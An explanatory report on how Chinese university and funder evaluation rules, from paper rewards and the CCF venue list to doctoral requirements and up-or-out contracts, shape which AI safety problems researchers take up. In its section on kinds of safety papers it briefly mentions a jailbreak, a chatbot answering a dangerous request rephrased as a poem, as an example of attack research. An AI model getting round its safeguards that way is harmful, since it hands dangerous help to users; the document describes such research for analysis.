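# How Chinese University Evaluation Rules Shape AI Safety Research

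## How are academics and doctoral students in Chinese universities judged?

Since the 1990s, Chinese universities have evaluated research and researchers largely by counting papers in ranked journals and conferences. These counts have helped decide who receives a doctorate, becomes a professor or wins a grant, and where a university stands in the rankings. In February 2020, two ministries told universities to stop judging research by papers alone, and that reform is still under way.

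The rules cover every science and do not single out AI safety research, which is technical work on preventing harm from AI systems, including misuse, unreliability and loss of human control. Academics and students who do this work in a Chinese computer science department must meet the same publication requirements as colleagues who work on databases or computer graphics. If these requirements affect AI safety research, they do so by influencing which problems people decide they can work on while still meeting them. That effect is much harder to document than the rules.

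### How the SCI became the common measure

The Science Citation Index (SCI) is a commercial index of journals, now part of the larger Web of Science database. It records which papers cite which, and its publisher uses this to calculate an "impact factor" for each journal, roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive. The index reached China in the 1980s. Universities and funders chose to use it as a measure of research. Qian, Yuan and colleagues (2020) write in *Science Citation Index (SCI) and scientific evaluation system in China* that, as far as they know, the government never officially imposed it for that purpose.

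The physics department of Nanjing University seems to have done much to spread cash rewards for papers in China. Around 1990 it began to pay its academics 25 US dollars for each paper in an indexed journal, and by the mid-1990s it paid between 60 and 120 dollars. The university then ranked first among Chinese universities by number of indexed papers for seven years in a row, and others copied its evaluation policy and its payments. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) recounts this history as background to the first systematic study of such rewards in China.

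The three researchers sorted China's 1,236 universities with undergraduate programmes into 21 groups by region and standing, and searched for reward policies in each group. They found 168 policies from 100 universities, dated between 1999 and 2016. Many universities kept their policies internal, so the researchers used the ones they could find, and their sample of ordinary universities leans towards the stronger ones. The study covered only natural science, engineering and medicine.

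Payments ranged from 30 to 165,000 dollars for a single paper. To compare policies with different formulas, Quan and colleagues calculated what each would pay for a paper in a few well-known journals. A paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author an average of 26,212 dollars in 2008 and 43,783 in 2016. Over the same years, the average for *PLOS One*, a large journal that Chinese rankings place much lower, fell from 1,096 to 984 dollars. Universities were already shifting their rewards from the number of papers to the rank of the journal. The less prestigious universities paid the most. In 2016, a *Nature* or *Science* paper earned an average of 63,187 dollars at an ordinary university, compared with 38,846 at the 39 elite universities in Project 985, a state funding programme.

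Against salaries these were large amounts. The study puts the average professor's pay at about 8,600 dollars a year and the basic pay of a new recruit at about 3,100. A paper in a good information science journal, worth 2,488 dollars in 2016, came to about four fifths of the recruit's basic pay. (The ratio is rough, because the rewards are converted at market exchange rates and the salaries are adjusted for purchasing power.)

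Quan and colleagues retell an extreme case of what the payments could encourage, though they did not test whether the payments caused anyone to publish more. Between 2004 and 2009, a professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in one crystallography journal, each reporting new crystal structures from the same laboratory, and collected more than half of the reward money the university paid out. The reward formula paid more for this string of similar, quickly finished results than for a long project with an uncertain end.

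The payments officially ended with the 2020 reform, which forbade universities to offer financial incentives tied to SCI measures, according to *The End of Publish or Perish?*, a short paper on the new policy from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. But universities used these measures for much more than bonuses, and administrators had reasons for relying on them that the ban did not remove.

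They wanted Chinese scientists to meet international standards and keep up with the research frontier. They also wanted criteria that were objective and easy to quantify, according to Qian and colleagues. With a count, a committee could compare candidates whose work its members could not read, though some of these comparisons were misleading because citation habits differ greatly between disciplines. A young academic could also know in advance what a promotion would take.

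Counts also offered some protection against favouritism. The alternative is judgement by colleagues, and Qian and colleagues argue that in China personal networks of mutual obligation (*guanxi*) could easily capture it. They think the SCI is likely to be fairer than a home-made method, especially to researchers early in their careers or without a well-known pedigree. Zhang and Sivertsen (2020), in *The New Research Assessment Reform in China and Its Implementation*, raise a similar worry about review inside a single university. They suggest that young researchers may feel it most, because they are used to foreign reviewers who do not know them. Both arguments rest on experience, and neither work measures how often favouritism decides a case. Review by journals can also be manipulated. In 2017 the journal *Tumor Biology* retracted 107 papers by Chinese authors after it emerged that the authors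 had supplied made-up contact details for reviewers.

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, but the SCI indexes journals, so they needed another measure. Chinese computer science departments mostly use the China Computer Federation's list of recommended conferences and journals (the CCF list), which sorts venues into classes A, B and C. A Class A paper is one published in a venue in the top class, A.

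### From applicant to doctor

Beijing Jiaotong University starts counting students' papers before they enrol. Its 2025 applicants for an academic doctorate in computer science had to fill in the *学术型博士考生科研创新能力评价信息表* (2024), a form for assessing their capacity for research. The form has columns for each paper's index, SCI tier and CCF class, and applicants may list only papers that a journal has accepted or published.

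Once enrolled, students compete for scholarships on similar terms. Under the Beijing Institute of Technology computer science school's instructions for the national scholarship, *计算机学院2024年国家奖学金证明材料要求* (2024), conference papers count as evidence only if they are full-length Class A papers. Patents, prizes, technical standards and high places in competitions also count.

A doctorate requires a thesis, a review by outside experts and a defence before a committee. Many schools also require publications, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty. Three current rules for academic doctorates in computer science give an idea of the range.

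- The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) sets its requirements in USTC's *信息与智能学部研究生学位申请要求*, in force since 1 May 2026. A student needs one top-tier output and one second-tier output, or three second-tier outputs, or two second-tier and two third-tier, or one second-tier and three third-tier. Papers in CCF classes A, B and C fall into the top, second and third tier respectively.
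- Zhejiang University of Technology (浙江工业大学, 2025) asks students who entered in 2024 or later for one paper in its first category, which includes Class A papers, or two in its second, or three in its fourth or better with at least one journal paper from the third or better. A single third-category journal paper will do if the student also has two achievements of other kinds, such as a major prize and a patent in use.
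- Changchun University of Science and Technology (长春理工大学, 2025) requires between two and four outputs, fewer if they rank higher. Whatever the mix, at least one must be a paper in an SCI journal in the third zone or above of a ranking by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. As Quan and colleagues describe that ranking, the top three zones hold about the upper half of the journals in each discipline.

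The rules on which papers count matter nearly as much as the number required. Changchun doesn't count an accepted paper until it is published, at least online, and a student with two Class A conference papers still needs the compulsory journal article. USTC and Zhejiang University of Technology are more favorable to conference papers and generally count a paper once the venue has accepted it. At USTC, a short paper at a Class A conference drops one tier, and a paper at one of the conference's workshops, where researchers often present early or unusual work, counts only in the third tier.

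USTC has raised its requirement during the reform. Under the 2020 edition of its *信息与智能学部研究生学位授予标准*, a student could apply for the degree with one top-tier output, such as a Class A paper, or with two second-tier outputs, or with one second-tier and two third-tier outputs. A student with one Class A paper now needs at least one more publication or equivalent. The next version, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, keeps the current numbers.

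All three universities count some things other than papers, and two let some students bypass the list. Zhejiang University of Technology waives the publication requirement if every anonymous reviewer approves the thesis for defence at the first attempt and at least two thirds of them give it 90 marks or more. A USTC student who has built, for example, a large software system can apply on the basis of letters from at least five internationally known experts. The rules do not show how many students graduate by these routes. Neither looks easy to plan a doctorate around. At Zhejiang University of Technology, for instance, students cannot know the reviewers' marks until the thesis is finished.

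### What the Degree Law changed

National law does not require any of these publications. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国学位法* (Degree Law, 2024) took effect on 1 January 2025. Under Article 21, a doctoral candidate must pass the required courses, complete training in research or professional practice, and defend either a thesis or "prescribed practical results". The candidate must also have produced something innovative, in scholarship for an academic degree or in practice for a professional one. Article 22 leaves it to each university to set detailed standards for each discipline, after hearing from the people concerned, and to make them public. Universities' publication lists are part of these standards.

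Doctoral candidates on the practical route can graduate without a traditional thesis. Zheng Hehui, an engineering candidate at Southeast University in Nanjing, did so by presenting a set of interlocking reinforced-steel blocks for supporting a bridge pylon (Kim, 2026, *Practical focus on prototypes, not paper writing*).

Most doctoral students in computer science who want a research career will probably never use the practical route. Candidates for academic degrees must still defend a thesis, and the practical route is for professional degrees, where each university decides whether to offer it, according to *《学位法》百问百答* (A Hundred Questions and Answers on the Degree Law, 2024), China University of Political Science and Law's official guide, commissioned by the office that runs China's national degree committee. The guide also cites a ruling, which the Supreme People's Court published as a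 model for other courts, that judges should uphold the academic standards a university sets within its own sphere and decisions based on them. A student who objects to a publication requirement itself therefore has little chance in court.

Even a professional degree may require papers. Zhejiang University of Technology normally requires its professional doctoral candidates to have at least one listed paper as well as a practical result, such as a technical standard or a patent that has earned 300,000 yuan. The exception is again a thesis with outstanding reviews.

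### From first post to the national rankings

Graduates who stay in academia face the same measures again, with more at stake. Zhang and Sivertsen write that, before the reform, Web of Science indicators had become central to decisions on hiring, promotion, awards and funding, and to the rankings of universities and disciplines. They call the indicators an "evaluation currency" used at every level of the system. Many new academics also have to publish before a deadline, because they hold up-or-out contracts, under which they must be promoted by the end of a fixed term or leave. The most successful academics compete for talent titles, which are awards that bring a named status and money.

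Grant applications have changed more visibly than most other stages of evaluation. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, since 2020 applicants to the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of basic research, may list only five representative papers, without citation scores. Applicants still name the journals and conferences, however, and some researchers who were told of the change feared that reviewers would keep judging papers by where they appeared.

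Universities are assessed too. Quan and colleagues write that universities have needed indexed papers for their rankings and funding applications, and that a lot of money was at stake. Between 2002 and 2015, the average budget of a university in one of the two elite state programmes was about twelve times that of an ordinary one. The state also reviews individual disciplines. According to the official guide, a new doctoral programme is assessed after three years, and established ones are assessed every six. Under the Degree Law, a programme that fails must correct its problems, and in serious cases it loses the right to award degrees. The law does not mention papers as a criterion here either.

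Pressure to publish passes down from universities to academics and their students. Ministries and ranking bodies judge the university, which sets publication targets for its staff. The Max Planck Institute reports that these targets are often high. Academics with targets to meet run groups made up largely of doctoral students, who have requirements of their own. USTC and Zhejiang University of Technology both require, with limited exceptions, that the university be the first affiliation listed on a student's paper. Both also let a student count a paper as second author if the supervisor is first. One paper can therefore count towards the student's degree, the supervisor's next promotion and the university's total. Supervisors also share some of the risk. If a student at Zhejiang University of Technology graduates on the basis of an accepted paper that does not meet the rules once published,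 the university revokes the degree and holds the supervisor responsible.

The evidence for each of these links comes from separate rules and commentaries, so joining them into a chain takes some inference, though Chinese observers describe the whole in much the same way. Liu (刘, 2026), an education scholar at Xiamen University, argues in *办怎样的大学就要用怎样的标尺评价* that each kind of university needs its own yardstick. Liu complains that outside measures such as rankings, paper counts and talent titles have long applied to every university alike, with the result that everyone does research and writes papers. Writing in July 2026, more than six years after the reform began, Liu still presents a lower weight for paper counts at the leading universities as a goal.

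### Safety papers and the choice of problem

AI safety researchers can meet these requirements with many kinds of paper, but three matter most for judging whether the rules shape the field. A benchmark paper mainly presents a test that scores models on some property, such as a set of a thousand requests for help with crimes and a method for scoring how often each chatbot refuses. A dataset paper mainly presents a collection of examples for training or testing models, such as fifty thousand chatbot replies that human readers have labelled harmful or harmless. An attack paper shows that a model or its safeguards can be made to fail. For example, it might show that a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in plain language will answer the same request written as a poem. One project can produce a benchmark, a dataset and an attack, in which case the paper's label depends on which of them is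 its main product.

Other safety questions are harder to divide into papers. To find out whether a training method that keeps today's models honest will still work on much more capable ones, a group would have to repeat its experiments over several years as new generations of models appear. A student might also spend two years trying to work out from a model's internal calculations what goal it is pursuing, then learn that the chosen approach does not work. That negative result would help other researchers, but it is probably harder to publish in a Class A venue than a new attack with a high success rate. A student who needs two or three acceptances before applying for a degree therefore risks the degree by taking up such a problem. If enough people reasonably avoid that risk, the problem will stay unsolved, however important it is to the safe use of AI.

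At least one large computing faculty recognises that counting outputs can conflict with long projects. Harbin Institute of Technology's *计算学部关于博士研究生在攻读学位期间取得创新性成果的要求* (2020), its rules on the results that doctoral students must achieve, lists the usual combinations of ranked outputs but makes an exception for basic and original work. Under this exception, a supervisor may put successive doctoral students onto one frontier problem in the hope of an eventual breakthrough. A student who finishes without the listed outputs can still apply for the degree if experts in the field and the supervisor recognise the interim results as good, the thesis is of a high standard and the degree committee agrees. The committee decides case by case, so a student starting on such a problem does not know whether the exception will apply.

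## What does the China Computer Federation's list count, and what does it leave out?

The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, sets the classes that these rules rely on heavily, and it also groups the venues on its list by field. AI safety is not one of the fields, so a safety paper in a CCF-listed venue usually falls under artificial intelligence, network and information security, or human–computer interaction.

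Another society, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, has a list of its own that does include a field called 伦理安全, "ethics and safety", according to Li's copy of it, *中国人工智能学会(CAAI)推荐国际学术期刊和会议目录*. (The word 安全 means both safety and security, so the field may be broader than the English suggests.)

### Who draws up the list

The Federation's Academic Work Committee handles revisions, and venues apply to it for a place on the list. In the copy of the 2022 edition that East China Normal University hosts, a colour key marks new venues as having applied directly for class A, B or C. The revision for that edition took more than two years, from January 2021 to March 2023.

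A smaller revision in 2024 shows roughly how the committee changes the list. According to the China Computer Federation's (2024) notice about renamed venues, *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录部分期刊、会议更名通知*, the committee invited applications on 7 May and had received seven by 18 May. It reviewed them, posted its decisions for public comment and approved four. One was from a class C networking conference, Wireless Algorithms, Systems, and Applications, which had become Wireless Artificial Intelligent Computing Systems and Applications. The notice, which includes the updated list, has about 545,000 views.

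According to IRRJ (2026), an academic journal, the classes are based on academic influence, quality and relevance to computer science. These criteria leave a good deal to judgement. For example, the Federation puts the Conference on Learning Theory in class B, while the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence puts it in class A. The Federation also ranks some of its own journals and conferences, though not in the top class. Its journal on pervasive computing is in class B, and its conference on language processing is in class C.

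Computer scientists elsewhere grade conferences too. CORE, which runs an international ranking from Australia, reserves its highest grade, A*, for flagship conferences. In its 2026 round, it chose 34 venues for compulsory review. CORE received no case for six of them and moved four of those from A to B.

The CCF list is formally advisory. The Federation calls the venues "recommended", and the state news agency Xinhua describes the catalogue as a reference list in *我国学术期刊自主评价体系入选全球受信任期刊列表* (2026). Universities gave the list more force by writing its classes into their own regulations, as the Degree Law allows.

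### The edition now in force

The first edition appeared in 2010, the fourth in December 2015 and the fifth in April 2019. The sixth, usually called the 2022 edition, came out in March 2023. The current one appears to be a seventh, dated to March 2026 by a page on a personal website (NeverGpDzy, 2026, *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition*).

In 2019 the Federation's list had seven class A conferences in artificial intelligence: AAAI, NeurIPS, ACL, CVPR, ICCV, ICML and IJCAI, as the trade site XCC (2019) reported in *中国计算机学会正式发布《中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录》*. An undated copy of newer classes, *CCF评级AI方向整理*, also has seven, but with ICLR in class A and IJCAI in class B. The evidence for this change comes from copies, calendars and news reports, not a Federation announcement, but these sources are consistent.

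ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is one of the three main machine learning conferences, alongside NeurIPS and ICML. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's calendar of submission deadlines, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, also lists it in class A.

The new class for IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, is already in use. An academic at Northeastern University in Shenyang labels *RegionCache*, an IJCAI 2026 paper by Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), "CCF B". In August, the technology news site Leiphone also wrote of a downgrade, in *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026), and reported that it had not led Chinese researchers to submit less. This is weak evidence that researchers ignore the classes, because many authors may not have known about the change when they submitted. IJCAI normally closes submissions in January, and the list's new edition is dated March.

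Other venues have moved up. EuroSys, a computer systems conference, rose from class B in 2019 to class A in the 2022 edition. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) made the same move, which matters more for safety research because attack papers often go to security conferences. China University of Petroleum (2025) listed NDSS under class A in a deadline calendar published for its computing students, and noted that the Federation's document is the final authority on all classifications.

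### Where safety papers fall

The table below shows the main outlets for AI safety research and their classes. The classes for AI and human–computer interaction come from the undated copy of the list with ICLR in class A, and the classes for security come from the 2022 edition. The last column contains outlets that are missing from the AI and human–computer interaction sections of the undated copy, or are of a kind that the list does not cover.

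| Kind of outlet | Class A | Class B or C | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI and machine learning conferences | AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | IJCAI (B), UAI (B), AISTATS (C) | |
| Language conferences | ACL | EMNLP (B), NAACL (B), COLING (B) | Conference on Language Modeling |
| Computer vision conferences | CVPR, ICCV | ECCV (B) | |
| Human–computer interaction conferences | CHI, CSCW | IUI (B) | |
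| Security conferences | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS | | |
| AI journals | *Artificial Intelligence*, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, *IEEE TPAMI* | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (B), *Machine Learning* (B), *TACL* (B) | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* |
| Security journals | *IEEE TDSC*, *IEEE TIFS* | *Computers & Security* (B) | |
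| Conferences on AI and society | | | FAccT; AI, Ethics, and Society |
| Other outlets | | | Workshops attached to conferences, preprints, technical reports, forum posts |

Class A is small, holding seven of the 43 conferences and four of the 64 journals in the AI section. But it includes all the largest machine learning conferences and the four main security conferences, so safety researchers have plenty of places to submit their work. A paper on a new way to make a chatbot ignore its safeguards could go to either group. A safety paper's subject therefore rarely keeps it off the list, and the form in which it is published matters more.

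The AI section of the copied list omits *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that reviews papers on a rolling schedule, so authors do not have to work towards a conference deadline. NeurIPS chose 88 journal papers for presentation in 2026, and 64 of them came from this journal, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026). An author can therefore present one of the journal's papers at NeurIPS, a Class A conference, without being credited with a Class A paper.

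Workshops are another large outlet. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for this year's conference, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops*. Each workshop is a small meeting on one topic, and many invite papers. Safety researchers also publish long technical reports and post early results on forums such as the Alignment Forum, where colleagues can criticise them within days. The federation's list assigns no class to these reports or forum posts.

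Researchers don't lose credit by posting a preprint or discussing their results on a forum, because they can still send a full paper to ICML afterward. The list becomes a problem when the work never becomes a conference or journal paper, perhaps because it is a two-hundred-page evaluation of one model.

### Which papers count at a listed venue

According to XCC, the rule that the Federation published with the 2019 edition applies the list's classes only to "full" or "regular" papers, meaning long papers that the conference formally publishes. Even at a class A conference, the rule excludes short papers, demonstrations, technical briefs, summaries and papers at attached workshops. It also excludes magazines, including those of scientific societies.

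The Federation's list includes some standalone workshops. The 2022 edition has an international workshop on systems for digital audio and video in class B, and HotNets, a workshop on new topics in computer networking, in class C. The AI section of the newer copy has no workshops. A networking student can therefore earn class C credit for a workshop paper, while a student with an AI safety paper at a NeurIPS workshop can get credit only if the university counts venues that aren't on the list.

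The 2019 rule is harder to apply to newer kinds of publication. Since 2020 the major language conferences have published *Findings*, a companion volume for papers that reviewers judge sound but that do not get into the main conference. These papers can be full-length, but the 2019 rule does not mention them, so whether a *Findings* paper at ACL earns a student class A credit depends on how the university reads the rule.

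Dataset and benchmark papers raise a similar problem. NeurIPS introduced a separate track for them in 2021, and its *2026 Conference* page lists separate calls for the main track, "Evaluations and Datasets" and position papers. Papers in the datasets track are full-length and appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, so on a plain reading of the 2019 rule they should count as Class A papers. That is an inference, and a university could decide otherwise. The decision matters for safety research because tests of harmful behaviour and collections of dangerous requests fit well in this track.

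### How universities turn classes into credit

Chinese universities often do not count publications outside the list, according to the journal IRRJ. This is the journal's impression rather than a survey finding, and the published documents show more variety. Some universities adopt the Federation's classes, some add to them, and some make their own list.

Peking University's list for AI, *北京大学智能学科推荐重要期刊和会议列表*, includes every class A and class B venue in the latest CCF edition, but does not automatically include class C venues. It also adds journals such as *NeuroImage*, *Hearing Research*, *Cognitive Psychology* and *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which suit researchers who study intelligence in brains as well as machines.

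The Peking list refers to the latest edition of the Federation's list, so it changes whenever that list does, without a new decision by the university. The effect of a change depends on how a university groups the classes. IJCAI moved from A to B but stays on the Peking list, which includes both classes. USTC gives each class its own tier, so a student's IJCAI paper would count one tier lower there if the university applied the new classes.

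In August 2019, Tsinghua University's degree committee for computing adopted its own list, *清华大学计算机学科群推荐学术会议和期刊列表（TH-CPL）* (2019), for its requirements on student output. The committee consulted academics and statistics from publication databases, then sorted venues in ten research areas into classes A and B, with no class C. It encourages students to submit to class B venues but prefers that they try class A first. A list like this lets a university decide which venues count, but students are still recognized for where they publish.

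Chang'an University, in Xi'an, has a list for postdoctoral researchers that covers a wider range of engineering. It puts NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL, AAAI and IJCAI in a single numbered sequence with ECCV, a computer vision conference, and the IEEE International Conference on Communications. The CCF list spreads these venues over all three of its classes. ECCV and IJCAI are in class B, and the communications conference was in class C in the 2022 edition. If Chang'an gives all these entries the same weight, a postdoc there has less reason than a USTC student to hold out for a class A conference.

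Some lists of this kind cover undergraduates. Zhejiang University's *浙江大学本科生国际学术会议认定名单(2026版)* (2026), a list of the international conferences that the university recognises for undergraduates, includes the International Marx Congress and three of the four main security conferences (CCS, NDSS and USENIX Security).

### One year of work under one rule

USTC's current doctoral rule shows how the choice of outlet can affect a student. Suppose a student there spends a year finding out why chatbots become less likely to refuse dangerous requests over long conversations. The findings would be the same whether they appeared at ICML, at EMNLP, at a NeurIPS workshop or in a report on the website of the student's research group.

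The quickest routes to a USTC doctorate are one top-tier and one second-tier output, or three second-tier outputs. The table gives each outlet's tier and how many more papers a student with one paper there would need if the rest were all at class B conferences. This assumes that a higher-tier paper can stand in for a lower-tier one.

| Where the year's work appears | USTC tier | Further class B papers needed |
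|---|---|---|
| Full paper at ICML (class A) | Top | 1 |
| Full paper at EMNLP (class B) | Second | 2 |
| Paper at a NeurIPS workshop | Third | 3 |
| Report on the group's website | None | 3 |

USTC gives some credit for workshop papers, which the Federation's list leaves out. But the workshop paper helps this student only on the slower routes that use third-tier outputs. For example, on a route with one class B paper and the rest in the third tier, the student would need three more papers after the workshop paper, compared with four after the report.

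The report could still help under USTC's separate route, which relies on expert letters, but it would be hard to qualify that way with one year's findings. A workshop paper is less of a setback than it appears from the table, since many workshops let authors submit a fuller version to a conference later. The student might well present at the workshop to get comments, then submit to ICML to meet the degree requirement.

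Other rules make the gap wider. Of the three papers, only the one at ICML would count towards a national scholarship at the Beijing Institute of Technology's computer science school.

### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

Xinhua presents the CCF list as part of a "Chinese yardstick" for research that depends less on foreign measures such as impact factors. In October 2026, Xinhua reported that OpenAlex, a free database of academic literature, had included the list among 27 from around the world in its first collection of trusted journals. But foreign and international organisations run all seven class A conferences in AI, so the CCF has little say over whose papers they accept, though it can decide how much those papers count in China.

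This became a practical problem on 23 March 2026, when NeurIPS, which a US foundation runs, released a handbook for authors. Its new policy barred the conference from accepting or publishing submissions from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers more organisations than NeurIPS later said it had meant, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology* explains. The policy appeared to shut out several large Chinese technology companies, including Huawei.

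Chinese researchers reacted within days. Some senior researchers resigned over the policy, and the Federation urged researchers to disengage from NeurIPS unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Chinese Association of Automation also asked its members not to submit papers to the conference or work with it, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Chow's *The China Computer Federation calls for a boycott of AI conference NeurIPS*, a summary of a *South China Morning Post* article, goes further and describes the Federation as threatening to blacklist NeurIPS.

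The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) is the national umbrella body for scientific societies. Its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March, ended CAST's funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also announced that CAST would no longer recognise papers accepted there as "representative achievements" in applications for projects it funds.

NeurIPS apologised the same day and withdrew the broad restriction. It had meant to apply only a sanctions list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and it blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (April 2026) reports that CAST did not change its position.

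CAST's statement covers applications for its own projects, a narrower measure than The Wire China suggests when it describes CAST as refusing to count NeurIPS papers in assessing its scientists' work. The statement also allows Chinese scholars' NeurIPS papers to have recognised academic influence if the relevant national societies evaluate them fairly. CAST does not award doctorates or decide promotions at USTC, where a NeurIPS paper still falls into the top tier as long as the conference is in class A, as it is in the copied list with the new classes.

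Removal from the CCF list would have had much wider effects. Peking University's list, for example, would have lost NeurIPS automatically, because it takes its classes from the latest CCF list. Researchers planning to submit that year had until early May to decide, without knowing whether the paper would still count as much when they needed it for a degree or a job. Tsinghua has its own list, so it could have kept counting NeurIPS papers, but only by openly going against the Federation's advice.

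## How do talent titles and fixed-term contracts shape an academic's early career?

An academic who has just finished a doctorate in China often faces both an up-or-out contract, which usually runs for about six years, and fixed age limits in the competitions for national talent titles. A project that takes five years to produce a result can fit within both limits, but it leaves little time to recover if something goes wrong.

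### The national titles

The best-known titles in the natural sciences are grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. Scientists still call the top award Jieqing (杰青, "distinguished young scholar") and the next one Youqing (优青, "excellent young scholar"). The Foundation's guide for applicants, *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南*, now lists them as classes A and B of the Young Scientists Fund. Class C is a smaller grant meant to teach young scientists to lead their own projects. These classes are unrelated to those of the CCF list.

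The Ministry of Education has run a separate programme, the Changjiang Scholars, since 1998. Universities nominate candidates and appoint the winners to named posts, and the ministry pays a personal stipend.

| Award | Age limit | Money | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A (Jieqing) | Under 45 for men, 48 for women | 4 million yuan in most fields | 5 years |
| Class B (Youqing) | Under 38 for men, 40 for women | 2 million yuan | 3 years |
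| Overseas Youqing | Born in 1986 or later | 1 to 3 million yuan | 3 years |
| Class C | Under 35 for men | About 300,000 yuan | 3 years |
| Changjiang chair professor | 45 in the sciences | Stipend of 200,000 yuan a year | 5 years |
| Changjiang young scholar | 38 in the sciences | Stipend of 100,000 yuan a year | 3 years |

The figures for classes A and B are from 2024, the last round under the old names, when the Foundation was making roughly 400 Jieqing and 600 Youqing awards a year. The Changjiang figures are from the programme's 2018 rules. The overseas row comes from the Foundation's 2026 guide, *国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目指南*. The class C age limit and length come from the Foundation's *国家自然科学基金青年科学基金项目（C类）管理办法* (2026).

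The Ten Thousand Talents programme covers a wider group. The Communist Party's Organisation Department and several ministries launched it in 2012. They planned to select about 10,000 people over ten years and reserved 2,000 of those places for young researchers.

Applicants for the Foundation's awards choose their own topic and don't have to draw up a budget. They upload the full text of their representative papers and must state accurately what they contributed to each. Class C applicants also need some experience of basic research, plus either a doctorate, a senior post, or recommendations from two senior scientists in the same field. The overseas Youqing is for people who have built a record abroad, and applicants normally need a formal research or teaching job at a well-known foreign university, institute or company, with at least 36 months of continuous work there or in similar posts.

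A scientist can lead only one project in each class, so the awards form a ladder. Cities and provinces have added lower rungs. In its 2026 guide, *自然科学基金计划青年项目申请指南*, Shenzhen describes its own classes A, B and C as a talent reserve for the national programmes. The city planned about 50 class A awards of up to 2 million yuan, 100 class B awards of up to 1 million and 200 class C awards of up to 300,000.

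Shenzhen's application checklist, *青年项目形式审查要点*, requires class B applicants to have already led a basic research project at provincial level or above, and class A applicants to have led a national one. The age limits are also lower than the Foundation's were in 2024. For class B, men must be under 35 and women under 37. For class A, men must be under 42 and women under 45. An academic in Shenzhen who hopes to use the city's awards as a stepping stone therefore has to start winning grants soon after the doctorate.

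Hunan has tied its awards more closely to the national ones. Its 2026 guide, *2026年度湖南省自然科学基金项目申报指南*, renames them to match the Foundation's and gives some preference in the provincial class A to applicants who reached the final panel for a national class A or B award in 2025 but did not win.

Besides the grant, a title holder can usually expect a full professorship and higher pay, often with extra places for doctoral students, but the terms depend on the university's means and how much it wants the person. Titles, like paper counts, also give the university something simple to compare, according to *大学分类评价重新定义好老师*, a report on changes to the evaluation of academics by Wu (吴, 2026), a journalist at the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*. Wu writes that such measures raised research output for a time but also drew academics towards quick work.

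Universities have reasons to push staff into these competitions. In its guide, the Foundation asks them not to mobilise everyone to apply, set hard targets, or attach rewards and penalties to applications. This request suggests that some universities do so, though the guide does not show how common the practice is. According to 环球网's *推出7项改革!2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南出炉*, a news report on the guide, the Foundation also treats lobbying of its reviewers as a chronic problem and has promised to keep fighting it across all its grants, not only the titles.

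### Up-or-out contracts

Tsinghua University introduced up-or-out appointments in 1993, borrowing from the American tenure track. Jiang (姜, 2026), also of *Wenhui Daily*, recalls in *“全员非升即走”之外，还需要做些什么* that the aim was to break up a system of jobs for life and promotion by seniority. More than 100 Chinese universities now use pre-tenure posts, including about 70% of those in the state's "Double First-Class" programme for leading universities. China Newsweek takes these figures in *知名985，打破铁饭碗？* (2026) from a January 2025 study in the journal *中国高等教育*.

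A pre-tenure post usually lasts five or six years. An academic who passes the review moves to a tenured post, where later reviews are less frequent and normally have little effect on pay or renewal. University administrators set most of the criteria, which rely heavily on paper counts, journal rank, research projects and grant money. This description comes from a *Beijing News* commentary, *同济大学取消“长聘制”：激发活力还是制造焦虑？* (2026), and universities differ in the details. At Tongji University in Shanghai, a new recruit has six years to earn a tenured post and can apply after three.

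It is much less clear how many people fail. A tenured professor at an elite university in eastern China, identified by the pseudonym Lü Le, told China Newsweek that some of those who fail ask for a different kind of job at the same university. Few take one, because the work needs other skills and leads to a different career. More often they move to a university that is lower-ranked or further from the big cities, and carry on teaching and doing research. This is one professor's impression and doesn't include a failure rate. Even a good count of departures would be hard to interpret, because some people leave early for a better job and others leave because they expect to fail.

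National grants can affect these decisions too. In *上海一高校明确：不实行“非升即走”*, Yuan (袁, 2026) reports Shanghai Institute of Technology's announcement that it does not use up-or-out contracts and that winning a Foundation grant will no longer affect whether new staff keep their jobs. The university advertised this to young scholars at a recruitment forum, which suggests that they worry about grants affecting their job security at other universities.

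In August 2025, Ocean University of China also promised no up-or-out rule or competitive elimination for professors it recruits through its high-level talent scheme, and Hangzhou Dianzi University has dropped the rule for all its posts, according to *Beijing News*.

### How long a slow project has

The table compares the age limits for talent titles with the contract timeline for a hypothetical man born in June 1999. He finishes his doctorate at 27, five years after his first degree, and goes straight into a six-year post on Tongji's terms. The table assumes that today's age limits stay in place, with the 2024 limits for classes A and B.

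| Date | Age | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 27 | Six-year contract begins |
| Spring 2027 | 27 | First application for a class C grant |
| January 2028 | 28 | Class C grant begins, if he wins at the first attempt |
| September 2029 | 30 | First chance to apply for a tenured post |
| December 2030 | 31 | Class C grant ends |
| September 2032 | 33 | Contract ends |
| Spring 2034 | 34 | Last application for class C |
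| Spring 2037 | 37 | Last application for class B |
| Spring 2044 | 44 | Last application for class A |

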